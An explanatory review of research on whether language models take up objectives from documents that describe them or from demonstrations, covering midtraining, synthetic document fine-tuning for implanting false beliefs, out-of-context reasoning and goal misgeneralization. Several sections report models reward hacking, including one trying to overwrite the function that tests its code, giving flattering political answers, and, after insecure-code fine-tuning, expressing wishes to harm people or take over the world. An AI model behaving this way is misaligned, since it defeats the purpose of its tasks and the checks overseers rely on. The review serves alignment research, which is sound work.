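# Describing an objective to a language model versus demonstrating it

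## What is the difference between describing an objective and demonstrating it?

Developers can use two kinds of text to train a language model to pursue an objective, such as following a certain rulebook or favouring the cheapest option. A *description* states what a model or a person does, wants or should do, without showing anyone doing it. A *demonstration*, also called an instance, shows the behaviour itself, usually as a prompt with the desired response. Researchers often give one model both, which makes it hard to tell which of them led to its later behaviour.

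### The stages of training

*Pretraining* updates the network on a huge and varied corpus to raise the probability it assigns to each actual next token. For a text $x_1, \dots, x_n$, this means lowering the loss $-\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$. The resulting base model can continue almost any text but has no settled role as an assistant.

Post-training gives a language model an objective, mainly through the two methods named in *Reinforcement Mid-Training* (2025). *Supervised fine-tuning* continues next-token prediction on a much smaller set of prompts with example responses. Often only the response tokens count toward the loss, so the model learns to answer prompts rather than write them. *Reinforcement learning* provides no responses to copy. The model writes its own, a scoring rule or a second network (a reward model) scores them, and the update makes high-scoring responses more probable.

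*Midtraining* comes between pretraining and post-training. According to *OctoThinker* (2025), the term reportedly first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024. Liu, Neubig and Xiong still found no standard definition in 2025. Their paper, *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, uses the term for any intermediate phase, typically one that mixes specialised material with general text. Work on objectives uses it more narrowly. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), it means training a base model, generally before it learns to act as an assistant, on pretraining-style documents about the facts, rules or motives that should influence its later behaviour. A language model usually writes these documents. *Synthetic document fine-tuning* (SDF) is the general name for further training on machine-written articles, memos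 or stories that present chosen facts or values as ordinary text.

In Liu and colleagues' analysis, midtraining affects fine-tuning only through the weights it leaves behind, which are the starting point $\theta_0$ for gradient descent. Their experiments concern code and mathematics, not objectives, and the benefit was narrow. A midtraining mix with code cut a one-billion-parameter model's loss on Python after fine-tuning from 2.174 to 1.888, while a mix with general instructions did not change it. If the same holds for objectives, midtraining on descriptions changes the starting weights, and fine-tuning on demonstrations then updates them.

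### One objective, taught both ways

Baines and colleagues invented a world called Dispatch, in which AI clerks assign trading crews to voyages. They also wrote a rulebook for it, the Qalvori Charter, which never mentions money. A crew qualifies for a voyage if its skill at least matches the voyage's difficulty, if it has completed fewer than three runs that week, and if it holds any specialty the voyage requires. The qualifying crew with the fewest runs that year goes first. Days since the last allocation break a tie, then deferrals in the current quarter, then registry rank.

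One of the documents that describe the Charter is a post on a professional network by an invented dispatch auditor named Maren Vael. She says a junior controller asked why the automated clerk ignores how close a crew is to the quay when only registry rank separates two candidates. She replies that a clerk must apply the whole Charter and add nothing to it, because otherwise no auditor could re-run a decision and reach the same result. She goes through the checks in order, but nobody in the post assigns a crew to a voyage.

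In a demonstration from the same project, someone on a night shift pastes in the details of one voyage (three sailors, five days, difficulty 4, tide timing required) and five crews, and asks for a single ledger line with no explanation. The response is a line assigning the voyage to a crew called Kest. Only Kest qualifies under the Charter, because it has skill 5 and the other four have skill 2 or 3, but neither the prompt nor the response mentions the Charter. A model that has seen only ledger lines therefore has to infer a rule from the answers, while one that has read only the post is given the rule and has to apply it.

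A document can contain demonstrations, so the boundary is less clear than the two samples suggest. About half of the documents in this corpus contain them. In one memo, four crews are tied at 14 runs for the year and 18 days since their last voyage, and the voyage goes to the crew with four deferrals ahead of those with three, two and one. This is a worked example of the behaviour, regardless of its layout. Even the matching memo, which Baines and colleagues commissioned as a purely qualitative version, compares a crew with three deferrals to a crew with one and makes clear which has precedence. A claim that a model saw "descriptions only" therefore depends on what the documents contain, not just on their format.

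### What it means for a model to have an objective

Saying that a model has an *objective* means claiming that a goal explains its choices across many situations, including some outside its training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses a similarly modest notion, in which a model's behaviour is consistent with a goal in some setting if the model can be viewed as performing that task well there without further tuning. Several goals can pass this test at once, and the model doesn't need an inner representation of a goal, or anything like a desire for it, for that goal to pass.

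Even this modest attribution is harder to make for a language model than for an animal, as *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains. Someone watching a dog near unattended food can assume it wants the food and work out what it believes. With a language model, the observer is unsure both what it wants and what it believes, and many combinations of the two fit the same action. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that no one can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a measurement would show only how well some formal model fits the system. This objection is stronger against claims that goals are objects inside the network than against attributions that make predictions about new situations, because those predictions can turn out to be wrong.

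Behavioural tests also have practical limits. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that a model may fail a test because it lacks the ability rather than the goal. A model with quite different goals may pass when doing so helps it achieve them.

### Why behaviour in training leaves the objective open

Kest's quote for the voyage is 405 coins: 40 for mobilisation, 300 for three sailors at 20 coins each a day for five days, and 65 for the specialty. The next cheapest crew would cost 510, so a clerk who had never heard of the Charter and only wanted to save money would also have sent Kest.

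For their main experiment, Baines and colleagues deliberately used *ambiguous demonstrations*, in which two or more candidate objectives always recommend the same action. They built 8,192 examples, regenerating the prices in each until the crew required by the Charter was also the cheapest. They then fine-tuned two versions of GLM-4.5-Air, a model of about 110 billion parameters, on these examples. One version had gone through midtraining on documents about clerks who follow the Charter, the other on documents about clerks who maximise profit. On new dockets where the two policies disagree, the first chose the Charter's crew 90% of the time and the second chose the most profitable crew 92% of the time. The demonstrations were identical, so they cannot explain the difference. The setting is a toy one, most conditions had a single training run, and a much smaller model (Gemma 3 with four billion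 parameters) showed no effect of midtraining at any dose. But whatever the size of the effect, demonstrations that fit two objectives equally well cannot by themselves determine which one is intended.

Bayes' rule shows why. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the probability that an agent is pursuing reward function $R$, given its behaviour $\tau$, as

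$$\eta(R \mid \tau) \propto p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R),$$

where $\eta(R)$ is the probability before anyone has seen the behaviour. If two reward functions make the observed behaviour equally likely, the terms $p(\tau \mid R)$ cancel and

$$\frac{\eta(R_1 \mid \tau)}{\eta(R_2 \mid \tau)} = \frac{\eta(R_1)}{\eta(R_2)}.$$

The observations have changed nothing for the observer, and more of the same kind wouldn't either. Training has a similar problem. According to Shah and colleagues, two settings of the weights can both score well on the training data but differ on the test data, and which one training finds depends on the network's inductive biases (its built-in leanings towards some solutions over others) and on chance, such as the random initial weights. Earlier training on documents can also affect which one it finds.

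The standard illustration comes from CoinRun, a video game in which Langosco and colleagues trained agents by reinforcement learning. The only reward was for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the training levels. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level, dodging obstacles as skilfully as before. The *intended objective* was to reach the coin, but the *behavioural objective*, the one the agents appeared to optimise, was to go right. An agent heading for the tall wall beside the coin would have behaved the same way, but further experiments favoured "go right" over "go to the wall". Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, because in those levels the possible objectives led to different behaviour.

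It is not always obvious which interpretation is wrong. The same team trained an agent in a maze where the reward was a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time, but it had no way to tell from training whether colour or shape mattered.

Language models can also infer the wrong goal from demonstrations. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, a prompt with ten example dialogues in which the computer asks for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluates an expression. When given 6 + 2, which has no unknown variables, the model output "What's 6?" All ten dialogues were consistent with the goal "ask at least one question, then answer". The model missed the intended goal even though the prompt both demonstrated it and included an instruction to give the value once all variables were known.

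### Deduction, induction and abduction

A model is doing *out-of-context reasoning* when it responds to a new prompt by using or combining information from training that the prompt does not contain, such as an objective. In *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, Evans (2026) adds that the reasoning must be non-trivial, and acknowledges that researchers often do not know for sure whether a model has reasoned or memorised the response.

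In *deduction*, a model goes from a description to behaviour. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on statements about invented chatbots, including one that said a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German. The training text contained no German replies from Pangolin. When a prompt named Pangolin and asked about the weather in English, without naming a language, a successful model replied in German. It had turned declarative knowledge (that something is so) into procedural knowledge (how to act).

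*Induction* means inferring a general rule or fact behind a set of instances. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model on the distances between a place labelled "City 50337" and known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. No single document identified the place, but the fine-tuned model could identify it as Paris and answer questions about what people eat there.

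In *abduction*, a model uses instances to infer an explanation it has already met. For example, a model that has learned that the chatbot Pangolin answers in German may see German replies and infer that the speaker is Pangolin. The inference is only probable, since other things could explain the German. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, tested this by fine-tuning GPT-4o on descriptions of Pangolin and two other invented chatbots, with no sample dialogue. They then placed German replies in the model's conversation history and asked for its name. It answered "Pangolin" at least 84% of the time, up from 49% without any replies, and this increase is the evidence of abduction. GPT-4o failed the test for the other two chatbots, and the smaller GPT-4o mini failed it for all three.

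In that experiment the German replies were in the prompt. A second experiment moved the examples into training as well, which is closer to how developers combine documents with demonstrations. Imran and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to imitate Axolotl, a chatbot that favours words beginning with a vowel, in seven rounds on answers with a growing share of such words. The same examples worked faster on a model already trained on descriptions of Axolotl, which reached a share of one half after four rounds, while a model without that training needed all seven. It is less clear whether the model identified Axolotl from the examples. The rate at which it called itself Axolotl peaked early and was below its starting level from the sixth round on. The researchers suggest that catastrophic forgetting (the loss of old training under new) may be the cause. They also allow for a mechanism with no chain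 of inference, in which the name and the description lie close together in the network's representations and the examples activate both.

### The problem with a mixed diet

Suppose a model has read about the Charter and practised on unambiguous examples of it, and then assigns crews correctly on dockets it has never seen. It may have worked out the rules from the examples. But it may equally have applied rules it had read, or used the examples only to identify which of the policies it had read about was in force. All three would produce the same correct assignments, so success on new dockets does not show that the model worked out the goal from the examples.

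Researchers often test models on *held-out cases*, which are of a kind left out of the demonstrations. These tests help only if one also knows whether the descriptions covered those cases. Two of the Charter's seven crew-choice clauses, the weekly limit and the deferral tie-break, never decide a case in the demonstrations of Baines and colleagues, yet both appear throughout the documents. A model that handles a deferral tie correctly may well have learned something from the documents, since it could hardly have learned that clause from ledger lines in which deferrals never mattered. The same doubt applies to any model organism (a model deliberately trained to have a known trait so that researchers can study it) trained on both descriptions and demonstrations, including one built around the biases of reward models.

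A model trained without the documents has still learned relevant information in pretraining. Berglund and colleagues note that GPT-3 had already learned what answering in German involves, and they propose a harder test using tasks with no examples in pretraining. Baines and colleagues made Dispatch fictional to avoid such associations, but they still expect a base model to lean somewhat towards profit, so they ran controls that were not trained on documents about either policy.

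## Can a model take up an objective it has only read about?

A model can, to some extent, take up an objective it has only read about. Two teams, one in 2023 and the other in 2025, trained models on descriptions of a behaviour and deliberately kept examples of it out of the training text. Both found that the descriptions made models more likely to act as described, though they still did so only in a minority of cases. Later work found larger changes, but its documents also include accounts of an AI system behaving in the way described, so those changes cannot be attributed to description alone.

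### The chatbot experiments of 2023

Berglund and colleagues described seven invented chatbots to GPT-3, including the German-speaking Pangolin, one that gives a country's international calling code, and one that answers every question incorrectly. At first the researchers wrote a single sentence about each chatbot and fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter model on 300 copies of it, for up to five epochs (passes through the data). On 100 test questions per chatbot, the model still did the right task at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before fine-tuning, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise in the automated scoring.

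The researchers then replaced the copies with 300 rephrasings of each sentence, which ChatGPT wrote in a range of styles ("Want German? Talk to Pangolin"), and accuracy rose to 17%. They checked by hand that no rephrasing contained an example of the task. Some training sets included demonstrations, but only of three other chatbots that were not in the test. Those demonstrations did not raise accuracy above the baseline when the descriptions were copies, and the rephrasings raised it without them.

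It remained unclear why rewording helps. A model fine-tuned on a sentence that begins with the name Johann Xavier Smith and identifies him as mayor of Icardsville in 2014 did not produce his name when given the office and the year. It had learned the fact only in the direction from name to office, and varied wording may help by teaching the other directions too.

Models found it much easier to recall a chatbot's task than to perform it. Given enough data, even the smallest models could recall the task in response to a prompt they had not seen in training, but they improved much less at performing it. This is partly because small models were worse at the tasks themselves, even when the prompt spelled them out. Performing the task was harder still when the prompt called Pangolin "Latent's AI assistant" instead of naming it, because the model had to combine the description of Pangolin with a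 separate document about which company made it. The best model scored 9% on this version.

The descriptions had a much larger effect once rewards were involved. The team fine-tuned two versions of LLaMA-7B on the same data, except that one version's data lacked every description of Pangolin. They then trained both by reinforcement learning on a prompt that asked Pangolin, in English, for a film review, with the reward

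$$R(y) = \text{sentiment}(y) + 10\cdot\text{is\_german}(y).$$

The first term scores the positivity of the reply $y$ between 0 and 1, and the second adds 10 for any reply in German. The version that had never read about Pangolin wrote increasingly positive reviews but never found the bonus for German, and its reward levelled off at 0.94. The version that had read about Pangolin was answering in German 88% of the time after 500 updates, with an average reward of 9.16. Reading had made German replies likely enough for reinforcement learning to find them. Afterwards this model tended to reply in German even when the prompt named a different chatbot, so the reward had made the habit independent of the description that started it.

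### How synthetic document fine-tuning works

SDF varies the whole document around a sentence, whereas Berglund and colleagues varied only the sentence. Wang and colleagues published a version of the method in 2025 that several later teams adopted. One of those teams, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), used it in *Believe It or Not* to implant false facts, such as the claim that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. Their procedure has five steps.

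1. The researchers prepare a *universe context*, several paragraphs about a world in which the claim is true, with background, supporting reasons and consequences. For a value, this can be a short account of a model that holds it.
2. A language model lists types of document that might exist in that world (news articles, textbooks, academic papers), then specific ideas for documents of each type.
3. The language model writes the documents, then criticises and revises them.
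4. The researchers put a fixed tag in front of each document and mix the documents with an equal number of ordinary web pages.
5. They fine-tune the target model on the mixture by next-token prediction, leaving the tag out of the loss.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a recipe for generating documents from 11 key facts, with 75 document types for each fact and 40 ideas for each type. That makes 33,000 ideas, each of which yields one to ten documents. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens for each claim, although models' answers typically began to favor the claim after between 2,000 and 10,000 documents.

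The tag and the web pages are there because models trained without them brought up the implanted claim in answers to questions only distantly related to it. One round of revision strengthened the belief, and a second added nothing. With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, models trained on paraphrases of the universe context answered direct questions about as well as models trained on varied documents, but did much worse when they had to use the claim while reasoning about something else.

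### What an implanted belief amounts to

In this work, *belief* refers to things researchers can measure. Wang and colleagues had already tested whether implanted claims survive scrutiny and how models represent them internally. Slocum and colleagues added tests of whether models use the claims in other tasks. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. A model trained on the cake claim might be asked to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. In other tests, the researchers warned the model that its fine-tuning had included something false, or had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the claim for four turns.

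Most of the claims survived. Models given a claim only in a system prompt also used it in other tasks, but often gave it up in debate. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) found a similar weakness in a hybrid method that fine-tunes a model on documents while the relevant fact is in its prompt. This method produced stronger beliefs than prompting alone, but models gave them up more easily when challenged than they did beliefs from ordinary SDF.

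Models held implausible claims less firmly. A model that had read that gravity follows an inverse cube law applied the law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that asserted it. This fits the view in *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* that language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs that one could look up.

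None of this bears directly on objectives. The documents make claims about the world, so they have no model behaviour to demonstrate (a recipe that calls for 450°F is probably the closest they come). Slocum and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not test beliefs about values.

### Why believing a description is not the same as having the objective

A dispatch clerk could know the Charter by heart and ignore it. In a base model, knowledge and conduct are closer together than that, because the model produces a character's words by predicting them, and whatever it has learned about the character affects the prediction. If $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the reply and $c$ the character who is supposed to be speaking, then

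$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_c p(c \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, c).$$

Documents about a character's objective can change $p(y \mid x, c)$, the replies to expect from that character. They change the model's own behavior only to the extent that $p(c \mid x)$ is high, meaning that the model treats the speaker as that character. Berglund and colleagues illustrate this with the example of Brad Pitt waking up with amnesia and reading in a newspaper that Brad Pitt must take a daily medication. He will not look for the medication until it occurs to him that he may be Brad Pitt. This is one reason to name the model in documents meant to change its behavior.

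A model that applies the description to itself must still work out what the objective requires in a particular case. McDougall, Conmy and Nanda report this problem with Gemini 3 Flash in Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (June 2026). They listed desirable traits, generated forum threads, emails, blog posts and research papers about a Gemini that has them, and midtrained the model on these documents before fine-tuning it on chats that demonstrate the traits. To measure recall, they asked questions such as "What are three important values?" and scored the answers against the list. Midtraining raised these scores much more effectively than chat training alone. But the early midtrained models, which could recall the traits, did not reliably show them in conversation. Midtraining produced no positive result for weeks, until the team made better documents,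 which improved results on most of the behavioural tests.

Those documents included worked examples. Before generating each document, the team's pipeline specified which trait it would illustrate, what Gemini would do as a result and how the text would convey the reason. The model's recall was therefore ahead of its behaviour even though the documents described that behaviour.

The team's advice on writing such documents is tentative, since they did not test most of it separately. The point most relevant to objectives is that if every document follows the pattern "in situation X, Gemini shows trait Y", a model can reduce its loss by learning to show Y everywhere. Giving the generator only a list of traits encouraged this, because it forced the traits into scenes where they did not belong. The version that worked best also explained how to trade the traits off against each other and when not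 to follow them.

A belief can also fail to change what a model learns from later training. Models that learn to reward hack (earn a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task) sometimes begin to misbehave in unrelated ways too. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested whether a model might avoid this if it had read that hacking was acceptable. Its corpus of about 56,000 documents and 200 million tokens described a world where people have come to see reward hacking as helpful for alignment. Training on these documents did not prevent the unrelated misbehavior. The researchers filtered their document types and ideas for diversity, which would not remove worked examples, but any such examples matter less because the result was negative.

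### Can reading about reward hacking make a model hack?

In 2025 a group at Anthropic tested more directly whether describing an objective changes behaviour. For *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two sets of documents. One set describes a Claude that aims above all to maximise its reward and hacks whenever it can, and the other describes a Claude that aims above all to fulfil the user's intent and never hacks. Both sets discuss reward hacking without demonstrating it, so the experiment tests description alone. They also use the related vocabulary about equally often, so mere exposure to the words cannot explain a difference in their effects.

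The researchers trained several pretrained models for three epochs on either the first set (150 million tokens) or the second (92 million). They then gave the models tasks that invite cheating, such as writing a highly persuasive phone review from its specifications, where a model might exaggerate features or leave out known faults. The prompt included sample transcripts, all showing good behavior. The models could reason in a scratchpad, which they were told their overseers would not see, and a separate classifier judged both the answers and the reasoning. The results for the two most capable models were as follows.

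| Model and measure | Before the documents | After "always hacks" | After "never hacks" |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL: reward hacking | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| XL: reasoning about reward | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Haiku: reward hacking | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Haiku: reasoning about reward | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

The second measure is more interesting for objectives because it counts cases where the model cites reward as a consideration in its own reasoning. It rose in every model trained on the "always hacks" documents, and rose more in larger models. Hacking itself changed less consistently. One mid-sized model did not hack more after reading that Claude always hacks, and the smallest did not hack less after reading that Claude never does.

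The change also appeared in other kinds of tasks. After light reinforcement learning that rewarded only the format of answers, the "always hacks" version of Haiku more often gave political answers that matched the user's stated views. It tried to overwrite the function that tested its Python code in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for a model that had read neither set. More realistic post-training removed nearly all the most harmful behaviour and left only small differences elsewhere.

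Another experiment resembles the German film reviews case. The team used reinforcement learning to train models that had shown little sign of reward-seeking after supervised training, on tasks that accepted both hacks and honest solutions. All of them learned to hack more, but those that had earlier read the "always hacks" documents reasoned about reward far more often while hacking. The description apparently still had some influence on what the models learned from rewards, even though it had little visible effect on their behaviour beforehand.

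This is good evidence that a description can change a model's behaviour, but the change was partial. The documents describe a Claude that hacks at every opportunity, yet the XL model hacked in fewer than one answer in ten. The training also used a very large amount of this text, and the researchers ask readers to treat the results as preliminary. A pretrained model has probably already seen many examples of people and programs gaming a metric. The documents may have taught it that Claude behaves in this familiar way, which is easier than learning an unfamiliar behaviour from a description.

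### Documents that narrate the behaviour

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, report a much larger change. They pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them on text that included about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems. They then described a situation to each model, told it that it was an AI assistant, and offered it one aligned and one misaligned action. A model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Adding documents about AIs that behave well reduced this to 9%, while adding documents about AIs that behave badly raised it to 51%. Filtering out most ordinary text about AI reduced it to 31%, so adding good examples had a larger effect than filtering.

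The gap remained after all the models had gone through the same post-training. When instructed in the system prompt to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Adding the documents only in midtraining still produced most of the benefit.

These documents, however, are full of worked examples. For each of 2,671 test questions, the team generated on average about 2,800 documents of each kind, in which an AI faces a similar situation, takes one of the two actions and has reasons for rejecting the other. A document may be written as a news article or a film synopsis, but it still demonstrates the behavior in the third person. The fall from 45% to 9% is therefore evidence that narrated examples work, but little evidence of what a description would do without them.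 Separating the two effects would require removing the worked examples from the documents, as Baines and colleagues tried to do with their Charter memos.

A LessWrong commenter on *Alignment Pretraining* guessed that much of the effect might come from how closely the documents resembled the test questions. Tice and colleagues had partly addressed this with a second set of 1,503 questions, drawn from textbooks, for which they generated no documents. Misaligned choices fell on these questions too, from 40% to 6%, so the model had not merely memorised which option went with which scenario. But these questions have the same two-option format and cover similar themes, and the documents about badly behaved AIs made no difference to the model's answers on them. When OpenAI trained a model the size of o4-mini on the same documents for *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), the expected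 differences appeared on the multiple-choice questions but largely vanished in more realistic tests. The documents seem to have taught the model more than the answers to particular questions, but less than a general objective of behaving well.

Documents about compassion for animals raise the same doubt. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Compassion in Machine Learning*, report that models became much better at noticing and caring about animal welfare after training on a small corpus of 2,200 documents that link it to good outcomes and to the identity of an AI assistant. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that the best way to generate the documents was to fill templates from lists of 50 institutions, 40 domains, eight document types and seven approaches to reasoning, and that appeals to trusted institutions were especially effective. The topics varied widely, but the wording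 was deliberately repetitive to reinforce the central associations. These templates could easily produce a document in which an assistant weighs an animal's interests before answering. Unless someone checks the corpus for such demonstrations, the result is not evidence that description alone works.

### Descriptions of what is not the case

Mayne and colleagues (2026) found that models fine-tuned on documents that frame a claim as false eventually came to believe the claim, according to *Research note on negated reward hacking*. They named this effect Negation Neglect. This finding concerns beliefs, so it is not evidence for or against learning an objective from description alone. The research note extends the question to behaviour by examining whether documents that present certain hacks as false still teach a model to use them. If they do, a memo denying that an assistant flatters its users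 could make the assistant more likely to flatter them.

The "never hacks" documents of Hu and colleagues did not backfire in this way, since they reduced hacking in most models. But they assert that Claude never hacks and supply an alternative aim, fulfilling the user's intent, rather than stating a claim and then calling it false. Even so, the XL model reasoned about reward more often after reading them. Hu and colleagues think this is because some of the documents discuss maximising reward, to argue that following the user's intent is the best way to do it.

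Models can discount a false claim when the rest of the training data contradict it. In another experiment, Berglund and colleagues attributed conflicting descriptions of the same chatbots to two invented news outlets and added unattributed descriptions that agreed with one outlet 75% of the time. For chatbots that had no unattributed description, the fine-tuned model gave the more reliable outlet's version in 92% of cases. The experiment tested only recall, but it suggests that consistent evidence elsewhere in the training data may correct a model more effectively than a disclaimer attached to the claim.

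## Can a model infer an objective from examples alone?

A model trained only on examples often learns more than any single example shows. It may be able to state the rule behind the examples, or it may behave differently on subjects they never mention. There is good evidence for both, but much less evidence that examples alone give a language model a goal it will pursue using methods it never saw in training.

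Suppose someone fine-tunes a model on examples in which it always chooses a lottery over a sure payment, without any mention of risk. The model might then recommend riskier medical treatments, which would be *wider behaviour*. It might describe its attitude to lotteries as "risk-seeking", which would be a correct *verbal report*. If put in charge of a portfolio, it might borrow money to raise the stakes, although no training example involved borrowing. That would be *flexible pursuit* of a goal, which is the closest of the three to having an objective in the sense used here. A model could do any of these without the others. For example, if fine-tuning had only made the word "risk" more probable, the model would give the correct report regardless of what it later chose.

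### Finding the rule behind scattered instances

The early evidence concerns facts and functions rather than goals. *Connecting the Dots* fine-tuned ten copies of GPT-3.5 on about 25,000 distances and directions from five cities, including Paris, identified only by code numbers. When asked which city a code number stood for, the models answered correctly 56% of the time on average.

In another task, each example gave one input and output of an arithmetic function with a random six-letter name. The fine-tuned models could write Python definitions for most of the simple functions, even unusual ones such as $x + 883$, but struggled with functions that combined multiplication and addition. They could also work out an input from an output, though their examples only went from input to output. To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers measured how often a model gave the same definition when asked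 about a different function.

A model can associate what it learns about a function with the function's name, so researchers removed the names in one experiment. Each example showed three inputs and outputs from one of two unidentified functions. Models identified the correct pair of functions more often than the baseline, but performed poorly in absolute terms. The researchers called the ability unreliable and thought it unlikely to matter for safety in the models of the time. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task they gave to both, so these poor results are weak evidence about newer models.

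Putting up to 200 of the examples in GPT-3.5's prompt worked worse than fine-tuning on them. This suggests that the fine-tuned models inferred the answers during training rather than recalling examples and reasoning about them when questioned.

### Describing a learned policy

In *Tell me about yourself* (January 2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues applied the same idea to behaviour. They fine-tuned models on examples that all followed one policy, without ever stating it, and then asked the models about themselves. In one task, the model might choose between a 50% chance of a large reward and a smaller guaranteed one. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), a model trained to take the gamble described its predisposition in such choices as "Risk-seeking". Models trained to take the safe option could report that too, which a general tendency to claim a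 taste for risk would not explain.

A second task trained models to write insecure code. The third, a game called Make Me Say, comes closest to teaching an objective. The model has to get its conversation partner to say a secret word without using the word or letting the partner work out what it is.

In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated all three tasks with open models. They fine-tuned the models using *LoRA adapters*, which are small sets of extra weights, and left the original weights unchanged. The table gives the share of answers that correctly described the trained behaviour.

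| Task and model | Adapters in every layer | Smallest adapter, in one layer |
|---|---|---|
| Risky choices (Gemma 2, 9B) | 100% | 100% |
| Insecure code (Qwen2.5 Coder, 32B) | 82% | 85% |
| Make Me Say, "ring" (Gemma 2, 27B) | 72% | 66% |
| Make Me Say, "spring" (Gemma 2, 27B) | 68% | 56% |

Bozoukov and colleagues give no figures for the models before fine-tuning, and some of the questions are easy. For example, "Do you write secure or insecure code?" allows a one-word answer. Others are harder, such as a request for a film title that contains the secret word. In the closest test to a control, the researchers altered a model's activations as training on the wrong task would have. Between 10% and 22% of answers still counted as correct.

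"Risk-seeking" is also a familiar idea with a familiar name. *Self-Interpretability* used a harder test, with policies that have no name. In that 2025 paper, *Self-Interpretability*, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose on behalf of invented characters. Each character had five random weights between −100 and 100, one for each attribute of the options. If option A has attributes $a_i$ and option B has attributes $b_i$, a logistic model of the choice is

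$$\Pr(\text{choose } A) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\,(a_i - b_i)\right)}.$$

The models were fine-tuned on 5,000 choices but never shown the weights $w_i$. Fitting a regression to a model's new choices shows which weights it is using. In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), these weights correlated with the intended ones at .84 and .87 in the two models. When asked how heavily they weighted each attribute, the models gave numbers that correlated with the weights behind their choices at .54 and .50. Models without the fine-tuning could not guess those weights (.10 and −.01).

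This result is the best evidence here that examples can teach a model something close to a new objective, because a model cannot guess random weights from common sense. It also shows that following a policy and describing it are separate abilities. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) therefore measures both *decision performance* (how well choices match the intended weights) and *faithfulness* (how well the report matches the choices). The reported weights had correlations of .54 and .50 with the weights the models were using. Squaring these correlations shows that the reports account for only 25% to 29% of the variation in the weights used.

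Models may not produce these reports by observing their own decisions. *Can LLMs Introspect?* points out that fine-tuning may have stored a fact about the model's preferences, which the model then looks up. That would still be striking, since nobody gave the model that fact. A more serious concern is how far such reports extend to behaviour that researchers have not deliberately trained. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models' descriptions of themselves mostly described AI models in general. Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better (a score of 0.35) than its own answers did (0.24).

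### Emergent misalignment

In *Emergent Misalignment* (February 2025; a version appeared in *Nature* in January 2026), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer ordinary programming requests with code that contained security flaws. The resulting model expressed a willingness to harm people and a wish to take over the world when asked questions unrelated to code. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not, so the cause was something about the flaws rather than fine-tuning on code as such.

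The headline rate depends on which questions are asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the often-quoted 20% comes from eight questions chosen afterwards because they produced interesting answers. The rate was 6% on 48 questions that the researchers had registered in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein wrote 240 unfinished sentences for models to complete, in categories such as deception and power-seeking. One is about what a person would do after being betrayed. A version of DeepSeek-V3.1 fine-tuned on secure code described ending the friendship, while a version fine-tuned on insecure code described confronting the betrayer with a gun. The researchers counted only the difference between the two versions, since any fine-tuning can weaken a model's earlier safety training.

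They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but it appeared in both training runs for only two of 12 open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B. Three others showed it in one of two runs. The two consistent models each have more than 200 billion parameters, which may help explain the weaker results in small models.

Other kinds of bad advice can have a larger effect. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial and sports advice with 168 prompts from outside those subjects. They gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time, respectively. The effect is real, but its size varies widely with the model, the training data and the test. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured rate also shifts substantially when a different judge scores the same answers.

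### Has a misaligned model inferred a bad goal?

One explanation of emergent misalignment is that the model infers malice from the examples. A programmer who secretly puts flaws in other people's code probably means them harm, and a model that infers this intent from examples of such code could behave badly on other tasks too. If this explanation is right, the examples taught the model something like an objective.

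The timing of the change fits this account poorly. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and found that it usually learned to write insecure code before it became misaligned. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding skill by the eighth of about 40 training steps, when its other answers were still no worse than those of the version trained on secure code. The model did not need a malicious goal to learn the task, though one may have formed later in training.

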